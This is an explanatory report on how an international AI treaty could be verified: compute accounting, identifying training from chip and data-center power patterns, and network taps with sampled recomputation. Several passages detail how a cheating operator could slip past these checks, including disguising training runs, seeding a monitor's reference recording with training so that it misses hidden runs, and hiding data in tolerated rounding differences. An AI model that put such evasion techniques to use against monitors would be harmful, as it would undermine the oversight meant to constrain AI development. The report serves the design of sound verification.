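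The verifier's margin for error depends on the size of the fleet and the compute limit. With 100,000 H100s, the verifier would have to know utilization to within 0.2 percentage points to rule out 5 × 10^23 undeclared FLOP in a month, even if every other figure were exact. Under a limit of 10^26 FLOP, again halved, to 5 × 10^25, the margin is about 19 points. But an operator could spread the forbidden run evenly over a year, which would reduce the monthly margin to 1.6 points. The verifier therefore has to add up the unexplained chip-hours from one month to the next.

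### Honest operators who look like cheats

A cautious verifier would assume a high utilization, so that no operator could gain spare chip-hours by exceeding it. Baker and colleagues recommend this, but honest operators with lower utilization would then have chip-hours left to explain. If the verifier in the example assumes 50%, the declared run accounts for only 5.6 million chip-hours. An honest operator who achieved 40% would have to explain the other 1.6 million, 23% of the total, and would submit exactly the same figures as a cheating operator who achieved 50%.

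Baker and colleagues say utilization can range from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the work, the hardware and the software. In 2025 they thought about 50% was already common in training, but several figures from 2026 are much lower. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) reports that training on large clusters inside Nvidia averaged about 20% over two weeks, compared with a healthy range of 35% to 50%. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports 21% in steady operation, but an average of 18% because training ran slowly after each restart.

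An honest operator running the 10,000 chips at 20% utilization could do only 5.2 × 10^24 FLOP in a month. A verifier who assumed 50% utilization would find 60% of the chip-hours unexplained, enough for an undeclared run of 7.8 × 10^24 FLOP, which is more than the operator declared.

Utilization also varies between stages of the same project. *EngGPT2* (2026) reports average utilization of about 21% in pre-training, with peaks of 31%. The average was about 8% in mid-training, an intermediate stage on more selected data, and utilization stayed well below 10% in the final stages. Mid-training took about 12,000 chip-hours. A verifier who applied the pre-training average to mid-training would accept only about 4,600 of those chip-hours.

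Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier could estimate the best utilization achievable in practice, instead of using a large overestimate. It could start from what developers have achieved with similar work on similar clusters, then refine the figure with theoretical models of how fast the work could run. They also suggest that the verifier could help the operator reach the assumed utilization. This would mean giving technology to a possible rival, although the operator could pay for it out of the savings.

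These remedies are sensible but incomplete. Estimates based on past results may miss a new technique the operator has kept secret, and Baker and colleagues concede that "significant error bars may remain". Technical help is also a bigger task if even Nvidia's own clusters average 20%. Accepting each operator's usual utilization would avoid false accusations, but an operator could then set a low baseline by running inefficiently for a few months and quietly improve later.

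A large remainder is therefore only a reason to look further. Baker and colleagues propose that the verifier first ask for an explanation, perhaps through a standing commission of experts like those in arms control agreements. It could then inspect the site more intensively, ask to see more of the operator's code, or in extreme cases demand that the operator switch off some chips during the investigation. An honest operator could show logs of restarts and slow software, but might have to reveal trade secrets to do so.

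### Estimating operations from electric power

Instead of assuming a utilization, the verifier could try to measure how many operations the chips performed. Power is the most obvious evidence:

operations performed = energy used × operations per unit of energy

This gives every operation the hardware performed, including any that developers repeat to save memory. Model FLOP utilization (MFU) leaves out the repeated operations, while hardware FLOP utilization (HFU) includes them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the example of an operator who declares a run of 10^25 FLOP when the chips performed 1.5 × 10^25.

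The verifier has to decide how much repetition to accept:

operations explained = declared operations × (HFU ÷ MFU)

Repeating the whole forward pass once raises the computation needed for training from 6 FLOP per parameter per token to 8, so the ratio of HFU to MFU is 8/6, or about 1.33. A verifier who allowed this ratio for a declared run of 10^25 FLOP would accept 1.33 × 10^25 hardware operations. An operator with enough memory to avoid the repetition could then hide 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. A verifier who allowed no repetition would prevent this, but would also accuse every honest operator who repeated the forward pass.

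Baker and colleagues propose that the agreement set a maximum ratio. The strictest version would ban repeated operations, but they say this ban would make training substantially less efficient. The method suits inference better, because inference doesn't normally repeat operations and its ratio is 1 by default.

Converting energy into operations is also difficult because the energy per operation depends on the number format, how much data the chip moves, and the chip's clock speed, temperature and age. Power is not expected to rise in proportion to MFU when a chip spends much of its time waiting for data from memory, so *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power* (2026) covers only work limited by arithmetic, which is typical of large training runs.

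The same power reading could fit different amounts of different kinds of work, so an operator could declare less work than it did. Suppose one server's readings fit either 100 units of training or 200 of inference, while another's fit either 200 of training or 100 of inference. The operator could do 200 units of each but declare only 100 of each. Baker and colleagues would have the verifier reject such a declaration, because swapping the two declared jobs between the servers would have got twice as much done.

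Finer measurements reduce the error but need more equipment. A few standard meters could measure a whole data center's power use, and the verifier would then have to subtract the power used by cooling, the network and ordinary processors. Measuring each chip separately avoids this subtraction, but could require redesigning the servers and installing millions of sensors.

### Matching each job's physical signature

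The third way is to compare the pattern of power or network traffic over time with the pattern that the declared work should produce. The verifier counts a chip-hour as explained only if the two match. This doesn't require converting power into operations. Baker and colleagues also recommend it as a supplement to an assumed utilization. If an operator found a way to train faster than the verifier thought possible, the software change might alter the pattern.

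The verifier needs to know what each pattern should look like. It could run the declared work on similar chips under its own control, but a manufacturer working with the operator might have altered the chips to give false readings. Baker and colleagues also don't know whether an operator could compress a job into fewer chip-hours while preserving its pattern. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) has since tested a related method on simulated data, and *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) has tested one on measurements from a real chip.

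### Peak rates and declared totals

The account also depends on the chips' peak rate. A manufacturer could help an operator by understating it, which would make the declared work appear to need more time. Even honest data sheets can be wrong in either direction. *LLMQ* (2025) reports that Nvidia's L40S reached about three-quarters of its advertised rate on a large calculation, while a gaming card, the 5060 Ti, reached 108%. Baker and colleagues suggest comparing the chips with known ones, or removing a chip's layers one by one and scanning them.

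The verifier must use the peak rate for the number format used in training. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) notes that utilization calculated from the 16-bit peak can exceed 100% when the chips train with 4-bit numbers. If the operator in the worked example had trained at 8-bit precision and 40% utilization, the declared run would have taken only 3.5 million chip-hours, leaving enough for a second run of the same size. Rerunning parts of the declared code should reveal the format, so this mistake is easier to prevent than an error in utilization.

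An operator could also inflate the declared work by claiming to have run the same job more often than it did, adding calculations to the submitted code that its chips never performed, or claiming that a large model produced answers a smaller one could predict. Baker and colleagues would look for duplicate jobs, search the code for useless calculations, and ask for intermediate results as well as final answers. They consider useless calculations the hardest of these tricks to counter.

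Honest operators can get the total wrong too. Pedersen and colleagues found a job on 288 chips that reported 54% utilization when hardware counters showed about 26%, because the software had miscounted the operations for an unusual model design. A verifier who accepted that count would have credited the operator with about twice the work the chips had done. This case suggests that new model designs will need careful checking, although Baker and colleagues think counting declared operations needs little new research.

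Counters inside the chips could replace some of these estimates. In controlled tests, Pedersen and colleagues used them to estimate utilization to within about two percentage points. The match was weaker for 608 real training jobs, with a correlation of 0.78. The counters also count repeated operations, and a verifier would have to trust that the operator had not tampered with them.

### Work that is not AI

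Physics simulations and other programs without neural networks also use chip-hours. If 5% of the 10,000 chips did such work for the month, they would use 360,000 chip-hours, more than the unexplained remainder in the original balance. Exempting those chip-hours without checking them would allow about 5 × 10^23 FLOP of undeclared training.

Baker and colleagues suggest that operators move such programs to ordinary processors where possible, or do the same task with a neural network that the verifier can check. Otherwise the verifier could rerun parts of a simulation from its saved states, or examine the code and the movement of data to confirm that the program isn't AI. If the work isn't sensitive, inspectors could look at it directly. Cryptocurrency mining is easy to verify because, as *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* points out, miners already produce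 a mathematical proof of their work. For most other programs, someone would have to develop a separate check.

### How close the method is to use

Baker and colleagues think substantial research is still needed to predict the best utilization and physical signature of a given job, design suitable sensors and tamper-proof enclosures, and detect code or data made to fool a rerun. They had not built or tested the system, and they expect operators will probably be able to get around it until researchers make progress on these problems.

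*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, which Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart of MIRI first published in November 2024, seems more optimistic. It rates the feasibility of compute accounting as "Medium", which means that the method needs some new technology that fewer than 200 experts could probably develop in a year. It also estimates that the method would take less than a year to design and implement. For that estimate, Scher and Thiergart assume political will comparable to the American response to the attacks of September 11, 2001, and they say they have low confidence in most of their ratings.

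Their other ratings suggest that a complete system would take longer. They give one to three years for installing sensors and one to five years for rerunning parts of declared work, which is needed to confirm that work for the balance. Less than a year is therefore plausible for the calculation, but not for collecting trustworthy figures for it. In a 2026 summary of the paper, MIRI still described indirect methods of checking chips as hard to protect against cheating.

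Scher and Thiergart also suggest a way to reduce how much the verifier must account for. If inspectors limit the network connections between small groups of chips, those groups can serve customers but can't easily join a large training run. The verifier then doesn't need to know how efficiently those chips work. The limits could fail if distributed training keeps improving, and they would hinder permitted uses that move a lot of data, such as processing video.

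Another approach is to count operations with trusted hardware attached to the chips. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) warns that ordinary accounting might miss deliberate misreporting. It sketches a system in which the operation count travels with the data from chip to chip. An operator could still try to restart the count by disguising the results of an earlier job as new data.

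Baker and colleagues expect off-chip measurements to work best when a relatively small share of undeclared computing is not a major concern, which they think is most likely in the early years of an agreement. Later, better algorithms would let an operator do more with the same number of unexplained chip-hours, and larger fleets would leave more chip-hours unexplained.

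## Experiments that identify workloads from electric power

Four studies published between June and November 2026 tested whether a job's pattern of power use can identify it, as Baker and colleagues had suggested. Three recorded the power use of real chips, and the fourth simulated a whole data center. All four included training disguised to look like permitted work.

### Why training and inference draw power differently

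The chips in a large training run exchange results after every step. *EasyRider* (2026), which proposes a new kind of power supply, describes these chips computing and pausing in near lockstep. When an H100 pauses to communicate, its power drops by about 80% within milliseconds.

Chips that serve customers independently of one another pause at different times, so their fluctuations partly cancel out. The total fluctuation then grows only with the square root of the number of chips. For 10,000 H100s that each swing by 560 watts (80% of their rated 700):

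in step: 10,000 × 560 W = 5.6 MW

out of step: √10,000 × 560 W ≈ 0.06 MW

The synchronized swings can be visible far from the chips. The American utility Dominion recorded data center power cycling about 0.4 times a second, which at first looked like a stability problem on the grid, according to Cheerla and Yogarathnam (2026), in *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?*

Training also differs from inference on a single chip, because it adds a backward pass and a weight update. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) found that the weight update was the easiest part to recognize. The chip's power dips briefly during the update, probably because the chip is waiting for memory.

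### Earlier classifiers and the 95% figure

Papers on AI governance have cited 95% accuracy for software that classifies cloud workloads. In 2024, *Governing Through the Cloud* described the software as distinguishing AI workloads across ten model designs. In 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* described it as "identifying AI training".

*The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) released readings of power, temperature and memory use from 3,430 jobs that trained neural networks on Nvidia's older V100 chips. *An Evaluation of Low Overhead Time Series Preprocessing Techniques* (Weiss, McDonald and colleagues, 2022) used this data to build classifiers that identified which network a job was training, with more than 95% accuracy. The data contained no inference jobs, so the result doesn't show that the classifiers could tell training from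 inference. Nobody was trying to hide what the jobs were doing. The test may also have been too easy, because readings from one chip could be in the training data while readings from another chip in the same job were in the test data.

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) tested whether a classifier could distinguish training from other work, which is the distinction that matters for a treaty. The classifier used once-a-second readings from the built-in sensors of nine types of Nvidia chip. It was right 98.2% of the time and misclassified other work as training 3.06% of the time. At that error rate, it would wrongly flag about 300 chips at any moment in a fleet of 10,000 doing permitted work. An operator could also falsify the readings, because they pass through software the operator controls.

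Gargiulo and Kulp avoided this weakness by measuring the current outside the chip. They recorded 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work on one H200, and their classifier sorted five-second recordings into training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy. Both classifiers did worse on some disguises that were not in their training data. In the hardest case, Rahman and Tajdari's classifier detected 43% of the training. Gargiulo and Kulp's detected 48% to 88%, depending on the model, and adding a rule that checks for the dip during the update raised this to at least 98%.

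### Comparing a chip's current with its declared work

In November 2026, Kimpson tested a method that needs no examples of training. The verifier records the work that the operator has declared and treats anything unlike it as suspicious. To avoid suspicion, an operator has to imitate the declared work closely, which is harder than looking unlike training.

Kimpson clamped a Rogowski coil, a loop that senses changes in current, around the auxiliary supply cable of one H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of data over 62 runs. All the AI workloads used one small language model with 168 million parameters. The permitted activities were generating text, processing users' prompts and idling. The other runs included undisguised training, five groups of disguised training, and programs unrelated to AI.

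The software divides the recording into five-second windows and describes each by 25 features of the current's pattern, ignoring its overall size. It scores the windows with an isolation forest, a model that repeatedly splits data at random. Unusual windows take fewer splits to isolate, so they get higher scores. Kimpson fitted the model only to permitted work, then set a threshold so that 5% of windows from separate recordings of permitted work exceeded it. For continuous monitoring, the software scores a new, overlapping window every second and raises an alarm when three of five consecutive windows exceed the threshold.

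The method flagged at least 99.9% of the windows that contained prohibited training, disguised or not. Kimpson then ran it as a continuous monitor on a day of recordings not used to build it. The recordings contained 188 usable episodes of training hidden among permitted inference, lasting from 5 seconds to 4 minutes. The monitor detected all of them, with a median delay of 3 seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

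These are strong results for a method built without any examples of training, but the margin was thin. The hidden run that most resembled permitted work had windows scoring as low as 0.658, just above the threshold of 0.629. Kimpson did not test operators who adapt their disguises to evade the detector. A real data center would also run many models under varying loads, and the verifier would have to record every kind of permitted work.

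A classifier also has to account for the permitted work. Kimpson rebuilt two of Gargiulo and Kulp's classifiers from their published data and applied them to the new recordings. The first missed one of the disguised runs entirely. The second detected that run but also labeled all prompt reading as training.

### How a bad reference recording defeats the method

The verifier has to record the permitted work on the operator's own chip, while the operator controls what the chip runs. If the operator secretly trains a model during the recording, the software learns to accept training as normal.

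The threshold is especially easy to corrupt. It is the score that 5% of the reference windows exceed, so once about 5% of those windows contain training, the threshold rises into the range of training scores. Kimpson added 18 windows of training (90 seconds) to 340 windows of permitted work. The monitor then missed every window of the hardest disguised run. It also raised fewer alarms on permitted work than before, so the verifier would have had no sign that anything was wrong.

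Honest mistakes in the reference can be easier to notice. When Kimpson left idle time out of the reference entirely, the monitor's alarm was on for 99.97% of the time the chip was idle. But when the recordings used to fit the model lacked idle time and those used to set the threshold included it, the monitor missed all 188 hidden episodes and never raised an alarm.

Kimpson recommends that the verifier ensure no training takes place during the recording, and later test the monitor with known training. Testing with openly run training is not enough, because the monitor corrupted with 90 seconds of training still flagged more than 99% of it. The test runs also need to closely resemble the permitted work.

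### False alarms in a fleet of 10,000 chips

One false alarm in 8.8 hours sounds manageable for a single chip. If a verifier monitored 10,000 chips separately and each had the same rate, the total would be:

10,000 × 24 ÷ 8.8 ≈ 27,300 false alarms a day

That is about one false alarm every three seconds. The estimate is also very uncertain, because the single false alarm came during 8.35 hours of idle time. Kimpson monitored permitted inference for only 28.5 minutes, without a false alarm. That is too short to rule out a rate as high as 6.3 an hour, or about 1.5 million a day across the fleet.

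To reduce the total to one false alarm a day, the rate per chip would have to fall by a factor of about 27,000, to one in 27 years. If 1,000 chips ran permitted work for 30 days without a false alarm, the verifier could be about 95% confident that the rate was low enough.

Combining alarms from many chips looks more practical than perfecting each monitor. Kimpson's monitor gave false alarms for at most about 0.1% of idle time, so up to about 10 of 10,000 idle chips might show a false alarm at any moment. A training run on 1,000 chips should trigger alarms on nearly all of them together. The verifier could investigate only when, say, 100 chips showed alarms at once.

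That would work well if false alarms on different chips were independent, but a software update could change the current in thousands of chips on the same day. Even without an update, a reference taken from about four minutes of one run flagged 29% of the text generation recorded on other days. The verifier would need references covering many days and a way to update them without letting the operator corrupt them. It would also need a coil and recorder for every chip. At Kimpson's sampling rate, 10,000 chips would produce about 345 terabytes of raw data a day, although equipment beside each chip could reduce this to a few numbers per window.

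### Looking for training in a whole data center's power

A meter on a data center's main supply measures the combined power draw of thousands of chips. In October 2026, Kimpson and colleagues designed a test that searches such measurements for the repeating cycle of a training run. The length of the cycle drifts as chips overheat or networks slow down, so the test tracks the changing frequency with a method adapted from sonar and gravitational-wave searches.

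The test divides five minutes of readings into 36 overlapping frames. Within each frame, it compares the power fluctuations at 23 frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles a second. A frequency's contrast is the natural logarithm of its strength divided by the median strength in that frame. The Viterbi algorithm then finds the path through the frames, with one frequency in each, that has the highest score:

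score = (sum of the contrasts along the path − number of frequency steps) ÷ number of frames

A path receives a one-step penalty when it moves to a neighboring frequency. Training can score highly because one frequency stands out in every frame and changes slowly. Inference produces scattered peaks, and a path loses points for jumping between them. Of the five-minute windows without a large training run, 1% score above the threshold.

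All the power readings in this study are simulated. The model of power use during training comes from *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (Ko and Zhu, 2025), which based it on published research because detailed measurements from large data centers were not public. Kimpson and colleagues designed the model for inference and have not checked it against real power measurements. They used real hardware only to measure the overhead that some of the disguises would impose on an operator.

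| Simulated condition | Training detected within five minutes |
|---|---|
| Steady cycle | 100% |
| Largest drift tested | 96% |
| Meter takes one reading a second | 33% |
| Meter averages each reading over one second | 32% |
| Power equipment strongly suppresses frequencies near the cycle | 45–63% |
| Most effective disguise tested | 27% |

The first two rows assume 20 readings a second. Two a second would be enough if the meter averaged each reading over half a second or less. Data centers may not already have suitable meters. At Meta's cluster of 83,000 Nvidia GB200 chips, the system that collects power data reads critical equipment every three seconds at best (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026, *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster*).

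Watching for longer helps to catch disguised runs. Kimpson and colleagues compare each window's score with 5,000 simulated windows without a large training run. They call the share that score at least as high p, and multiply together a value for each window:

value = 1 ÷ (2 × √p)

The test raises an alarm when the product exceeds 1,000. An ordinary window with p = 0.5 multiplies the product by 0.7, while one that outscores all 5,000 multiplies it by 35, so two of those in a row are enough to raise an alarm. Within a day, the test caught 87% of the runs that used the most effective disguise. It raised three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days without a large run, which would be about one every two years for a data center. Monitoring 10,000 chips separately would produce 27,300 false alarms a day.

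In experiments with a 30-million-parameter model, the disguise also increased the computation needed to reach the same quality by 93%, or by 81% after tuning. If that holds for large models, an operator would need almost twice as many chips or almost twice as much time to hide a run, and would still have only a 13% chance of escaping detection for a day.

### Real training cycles may be slower or smoother

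The frequency range in the simulation may be too narrow. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) reports measured cycles lasting from one second to tens of seconds, but the simulated test searches only for cycles shorter than about 3.3 seconds. Kimpson and colleagues say a verifier could search for longer cycles by using longer frames.

A harder problem is that data centers have good reasons to remove the swings, which can damage equipment and destabilize the grid. Meta developed software that keeps its chips busy during the pauses in training. Ardestani and colleagues report that the software completely removed the training pulses from a very large cluster's power draw and slowed the work by less than 3%. Utilities are also setting limits, and Southern Company allows swings of at most 10 MW at frequencies between 0.1 and 5 cycles a second. By the estimates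 in *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters*, 100,000 H100s would produce a swing of about 25 MW at their main frequency without smoothing.

An honest developer who follows such rules could therefore erase the evidence the test depends on. If batteries smooth the power draw, the verifier can place a meter between them and the chips. Software like Meta's makes the chips themselves draw steadier power, so moving the meter would not reveal the cycle. The verifier might then need faster measurements at each chip, but neither of the studies that used current probes tested chips running Meta's software.

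### What an alarm establishes

At best, a positive result shows that training took place. An alarm from Kimpson's single-chip monitor means only that the chip did something unlike its declared work. Programs unrelated to AI kept the monitor in alarm 99.8% of the time. The data center test detects a regular cycle, which can have causes other than training. In Kimpson and colleagues' simulations, regular bursts of customer requests and the cycling of a chip's power controller nearly always looked like training. Neither method can distinguish real training from a program that calculates every update and then discards it. Inspectors would have to rule out such explanations before treating an alarm as evidence of a violation.

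Confirmed training would still leave them without the model's identity, its training data or the number of useful operations. This is a serious gap under rules that allow small runs, such as MIRI's draft treaty. Suppose the monitors on a fleet of 10,000 H100s show that 2,000 of them trained for 10 days. At the chips' full 16-bit rate, the run could have reached:

2,000 × 10^15 × 864,000 ≈ 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP

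At 20% utilization, the run would have reached only 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP. The treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP lies between this figure and the higher estimate, so the inspectors could not tell from total energy use whether the run had exceeded the limit. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated from measurements on A100 chips that, in the worst case, power readings alone could not rule out more hidden operations than the chips could perform at full capacity at the declared precision.

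Inspectors would still learn much more from the monitors than from an inventory. If the monitors missed nothing, no training run in those 10 days could have exceeded 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, even at 8-bit precision. The limit would be five times as high if inspectors knew only the number of chips.

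## Recording network traffic and recomputing samples of the work

Power measurements can show that chips are training, but not which model they are training or for what purpose. To find out, Cankaya (2026) proposes in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* that monitors fingerprint all the data entering and leaving a cluster, and that the verifier later have random samples of the work recomputed on site. Nobody has built this system yet. Cankaya, a researcher at MIRI, published the design in June as a working draft and asked other experts to point out its mistakes.

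The draft starts with treaty rules that governments might want to verify, such as allowing only approved models to run, banning the use of models for fraud or covert propaganda, or requiring models to reason in text that people can follow. Cankaya expects totals, such as a model's training FLOP or the split between training and inference, to reveal little about compliance with such rules. An operator could use 10^24 FLOP to run an approved model for hospitals or for a fraud ring, and the total would be the same.

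Cankaya considers the second of these the hardest violation to catch. A system that could detect it should also detect unapproved models and secret training runs, because the operator would have to explain all the traffic with work the verifier can repeat.

### From the splitter to the verdict

Suppose a customer sends a question to a model in a monitored cluster through an optical fiber. A passive splitter, which can be as simple as two glass fibers fused together, sends a copy of the light to a monitoring device called a network tap. The splitter has no electronics, so both sides can use a microscope to check it for tampering. The tap also receives a copy of the model's answer, which leaves by the same link.

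The tap computes a hash of each group of data packets and outputs only the hashes. Its circuits do nothing else, and nobody can reprogram them. As with the weight snapshots in Shavit's scheme, each hash commits the operator to the data without revealing it.

The operator might still suspect that the tap leaks secrets, so another splitter gives the operator a copy of the tap's output. The operator recomputes the hashes from its own recording to confirm that nothing else is leaving. The tap could also be designed to hide messages in the timing or wavelength of its light pulses. To remove them, the operator's equipment converts the signal to electricity and back to light, and can send it on at random times. A further splitter lets the verifier's device confirm that the operator forwarded the hashes unchanged.

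The operator stores the question, the answer and all other traffic that passed through the tap. It also writes a manifest listing which job each stretch of data belongs to. The verifier keeps only the hashes.

Later, the verifier picks hashes at random and sends the list through a one-way link to a sealed room at the data center. The operator must supply the matching data, the model's weights and the settings needed to repeat the work. The room contains at least three small clusters, one trusted by the operator, one by the verifier and one by a third party. They use different hardware and software, so they are unlikely to share a flaw. Each cluster checks the data against the hashes, recomputes the answer and determines whether the work was allowed. If all the clusters agree, a verdict leaves the room. If they find no violation, the verdict can be just the hashes they checked.

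The verifier doesn't need to trust the AI chips that do the recomputing. A small, simple device can give such a chip the inputs while withholding the operator's claimed answer. Even a compromised chip then has to do the computation, because it has no answer to copy.

An operator that can't supply data matching a hash fails the check outright. If the recomputed answer differs from the original, the two sides would investigate, since the operator may have misdescribed the work or a technical fault may have caused the difference. If the three clusters disagree, no output leaves the room. A malicious cluster could leak one bit of information with each disagreement it causes, so the two sides would have to agree in advance on how many faults to tolerate.

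The design uses three clusters because rival governments are unlikely to trust the same chip. Nuclear arms control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and according to Cankaya they succeeded only with extremely simple devices. Network taps are common, and the exchange company Deutsche Börse uses 60 devices to record traffic in Frankfurt. But engineers do not yet know whether passive splitters work reliably at the network speeds inside AI clusters. The operator might also bypass the taps by sending data over radio or power lines, so the site would need sensors, filters and perhaps jammers.

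### What clean checks rule out

Suppose a share p of the recorded work breaks the rules and the verifier checks n random samples. The chance that every sample looks clean is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives the largest share that the checks could plausibly have missed:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n

If n checks find no violation, the verifier can be 95% confident that less than 3/n of the work broke the rules. After 300 clean checks, this limit is 1%, regardless of how many chips the operator has.

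The amount of computation in that 1% does depend on the number of chips. In a year at 40% utilization and 16-bit precision, a million H100s perform:

10^6 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 31,536,000 ≈ 1.3 × 10^28 FLOP

| Clean checks in the year | Share that could break the rules | Computation that could break the rules |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 38,000 (104 a day) | 0.008% | 1.0 × 10^24 FLOP |
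| 109,500 (300 a day) | 0.003% | 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP |

With 300 checks a year, the operator could hide a run of about 10^26 FLOP, a hundred times the limit in MIRI's draft treaty. Enforcing that limit would take about 104 checks a day, and a fleet ten times as large would need ten times as many.

A verifier can get the figure in the last row after one day rather than a year. Three hundred clean checks in one day limit violations to 1% of that day's work, or 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP. The limit for the whole year is the same because the year contains 365 times as much work and 365 times as many checks.

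Checking inference this way takes little compute. Recomputing 300 requests of 6,000 tokens each, on a model with 100 billion active parameters, takes about 3.6 × 10^17 FLOP. One H100 could do that in about 15 minutes at 40% utilization.

The conversion to FLOP assumes that the verifier samples in proportion to computation, but picking hashes at random samples in proportion to network traffic. Customers' requests create steady traffic, while a training run can go on inside a cluster for weeks with relatively little data crossing the boundary. Sampling manifest entries at random could be just as misleading. Suppose the manifest lists 17 billion requests in a day, and a forbidden job that used 10% of the chips appears as 1,000 entries. A random sample of 300 entries would have about a 1 in 57,000 chance of including any of those 1,000.

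The verifier could correct for this by making larger jobs more likely to be selected, but an operator could then understate a job's size. So the verifier must also check that the declared work accounts for the chips' time. Cankaya suggests comparing the recomputed work with the capacity of the monitored hardware, much as in RAND's compute accounting. The comparison requires an accurate inventory of the chips behind the taps. The verifier could also fill a server's memory with random data and ask for pieces of it back, to confirm that the memory holds nothing else.

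The bound also assumes that a check always recognizes a violation. If it succeeds only half the time, the bound doubles to 6/n. Software can easily tell whether a model is on an approved list, but recognizing a forbidden use takes judgment, and Cankaya proposes AI agents for this. A commenter on *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, the version of the draft posted online, objected that such agents would raise false alarms and that a cheating operator could hide among those alarms. At 300 checks a day, a false-alarm rate of one in a thousand would produce about 110 false alarms a year. The draft acknowledges that the two sides need a procedure for separating faults from cheating, but does not provide one.

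### Why an honest repeat can give a different answer

Recomputation is most convincing when an honest repeat gives exactly the same result. Often it doesn't, because computers round numbers as they add them, and the order of the additions affects the rounding. Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026), in *Hawkeye*, give an example in a 16-bit format whose largest number is 65,504:

(65,504 − 65,504) + 1 = 1

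65,504 + (−65,504 + 1) = 0

The format cannot represent −65,503, so the computer rounds it back to −65,504 and the 1 disappears. Badash and colleagues also give a short calculation that comes to 0 on one Nvidia chip and 0.002 on another.

In a language model, the order of addition depends on the chip, the software and the batch size, which is the number of requests the chips process together. The same question can therefore get a different answer when a server is busy. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which a model produced 80 different outputs from 1,000 repeats of one prompt, even though it always picked the most likely token.

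One method tolerates small differences. The operator and the verifier use the same random seed to choose tokens, and more than 98% of the tokens match. A verifier can detect within 300 tokens that an operator has secretly compressed a model to 4 bits per parameter. But an operator could hide messages in the differences that the verifier tolerates, or blame rounding for a violation. As the title of *Threshold Choice, Not Sample Size, Bounds Trustless Verification* (2026) suggests, taking more samples doesn't help if the violation fits within the tolerance.

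Exact repetition would remove this room for cheating. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) shows that inference with unmodified software can usually be repeated exactly. The operator has to record the type of chip, the weights, the software versions, how it divided the model among chips, and the batch size. Only the batch size changes from moment to moment, and recording it takes one number per forward pass. The exceptions were a few programs in which parts of a chip add their results in whatever order they finish.

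The verifier may not need the same chips that did the original work. Cankaya wrote a program for ordinary processors that matched an AI chip exactly on 71 million intermediate values from part of a 4-billion-parameter model. Badash and colleagues did the same for large matrix multiplications on three generations of Nvidia chips.

Rounding can also expose hidden work, because adding forbidden requests to a batch may slightly change the declared answers in that batch. This test can fail when batch size doesn't affect the results. Cankaya found that once prompts were longer than about 4,000 tokens, batch size no longer affected how the model processed them. Some developers deliberately use software whose results don't depend on batch size, though it can be slower. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) cites a loss of about 20% in matrix multiplication, and *Reproducibility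 is the New Copyleft* (2026) gives about 34% for one complete system. The Chinese company DeepSeek reports very little slowdown with its V4 model.

### Why training is harder to recompute

A request to a trained model is a small job that a verifier can repeat separately from other requests. The verifier can also process the question and answer together, which Karvonen and colleagues say is often three to five times as fast as generating one token at a time. A training step is much larger and depends on all the steps before it.

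For the hypothetical model with 400 billion parameters, recomputing a 6,000-token request takes about 4.8 × 10^15 FLOP, or 12 seconds on one H100 at 40% utilization. If each training step processes 16 million tokens, repeating one step takes 3.8 × 10^19 FLOP, or 27 hours on the same chip.

The verifier also needs the weights from just before the step. Repeating the whole run from a different random start would not help, because two honest runs can end in different but equally valid models (*SciCheck*, 2026). The operator therefore has to save the model's state at intervals. *OVIG* describes the choice of interval as a trade-off between how detailed the checks are and how much storage the evidence needs.

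Training on 13 trillion tokens would take about 812,500 of these steps. Saving the weights every 1,000 steps would fill 650 terabytes, not counting other data needed to resume training. Checking one interval by repeating the 1,000 steps between two saves would occupy 1,000 H100s for 27 hours, and 300 such checks would repeat more than a third of the run. Repeating 300 single steps would take only 0.04% of the run's computation, but the operator would need to be able to supply the weights from just before any step the verifier chose.

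Training also makes the network harder to monitor. The taps can surround groups of a few hundred chips for inference, but they may have to surround the entire cluster for training, because the chips constantly exchange large amounts of data. Otherwise the verifier would need to sample the cluster's much faster internal network.

Training is also harder to repeat exactly, because it more often uses operations that add numbers in the order they arrive. *DASH* (2026) reports that fixing the order can slow one common operation by up to 37.9%, and proposes a schedule that recovers part of the lost speed. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues found that the slowdown for training as a whole can be much smaller.

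*Different Parallelism, Same Bits* (2026) gives a much higher figure for reinforcement learning, a loss of up to 91% of training speed. The slowdown comes from making two programs, one that generates text and one that trains on it, add numbers in the same order. A verifier could probably avoid this slowdown by repeating each program's work in the order that program used.

Developers increasingly want repeatable training for their own purposes, which should make verification easier. DeepSeek's V4 software already makes training exactly repeatable at the scale of a leading model. *OPEN-1B* (2026) describes a small model whose developers recorded a hash of its state at every training step, so an auditor can check the run bit for bit.

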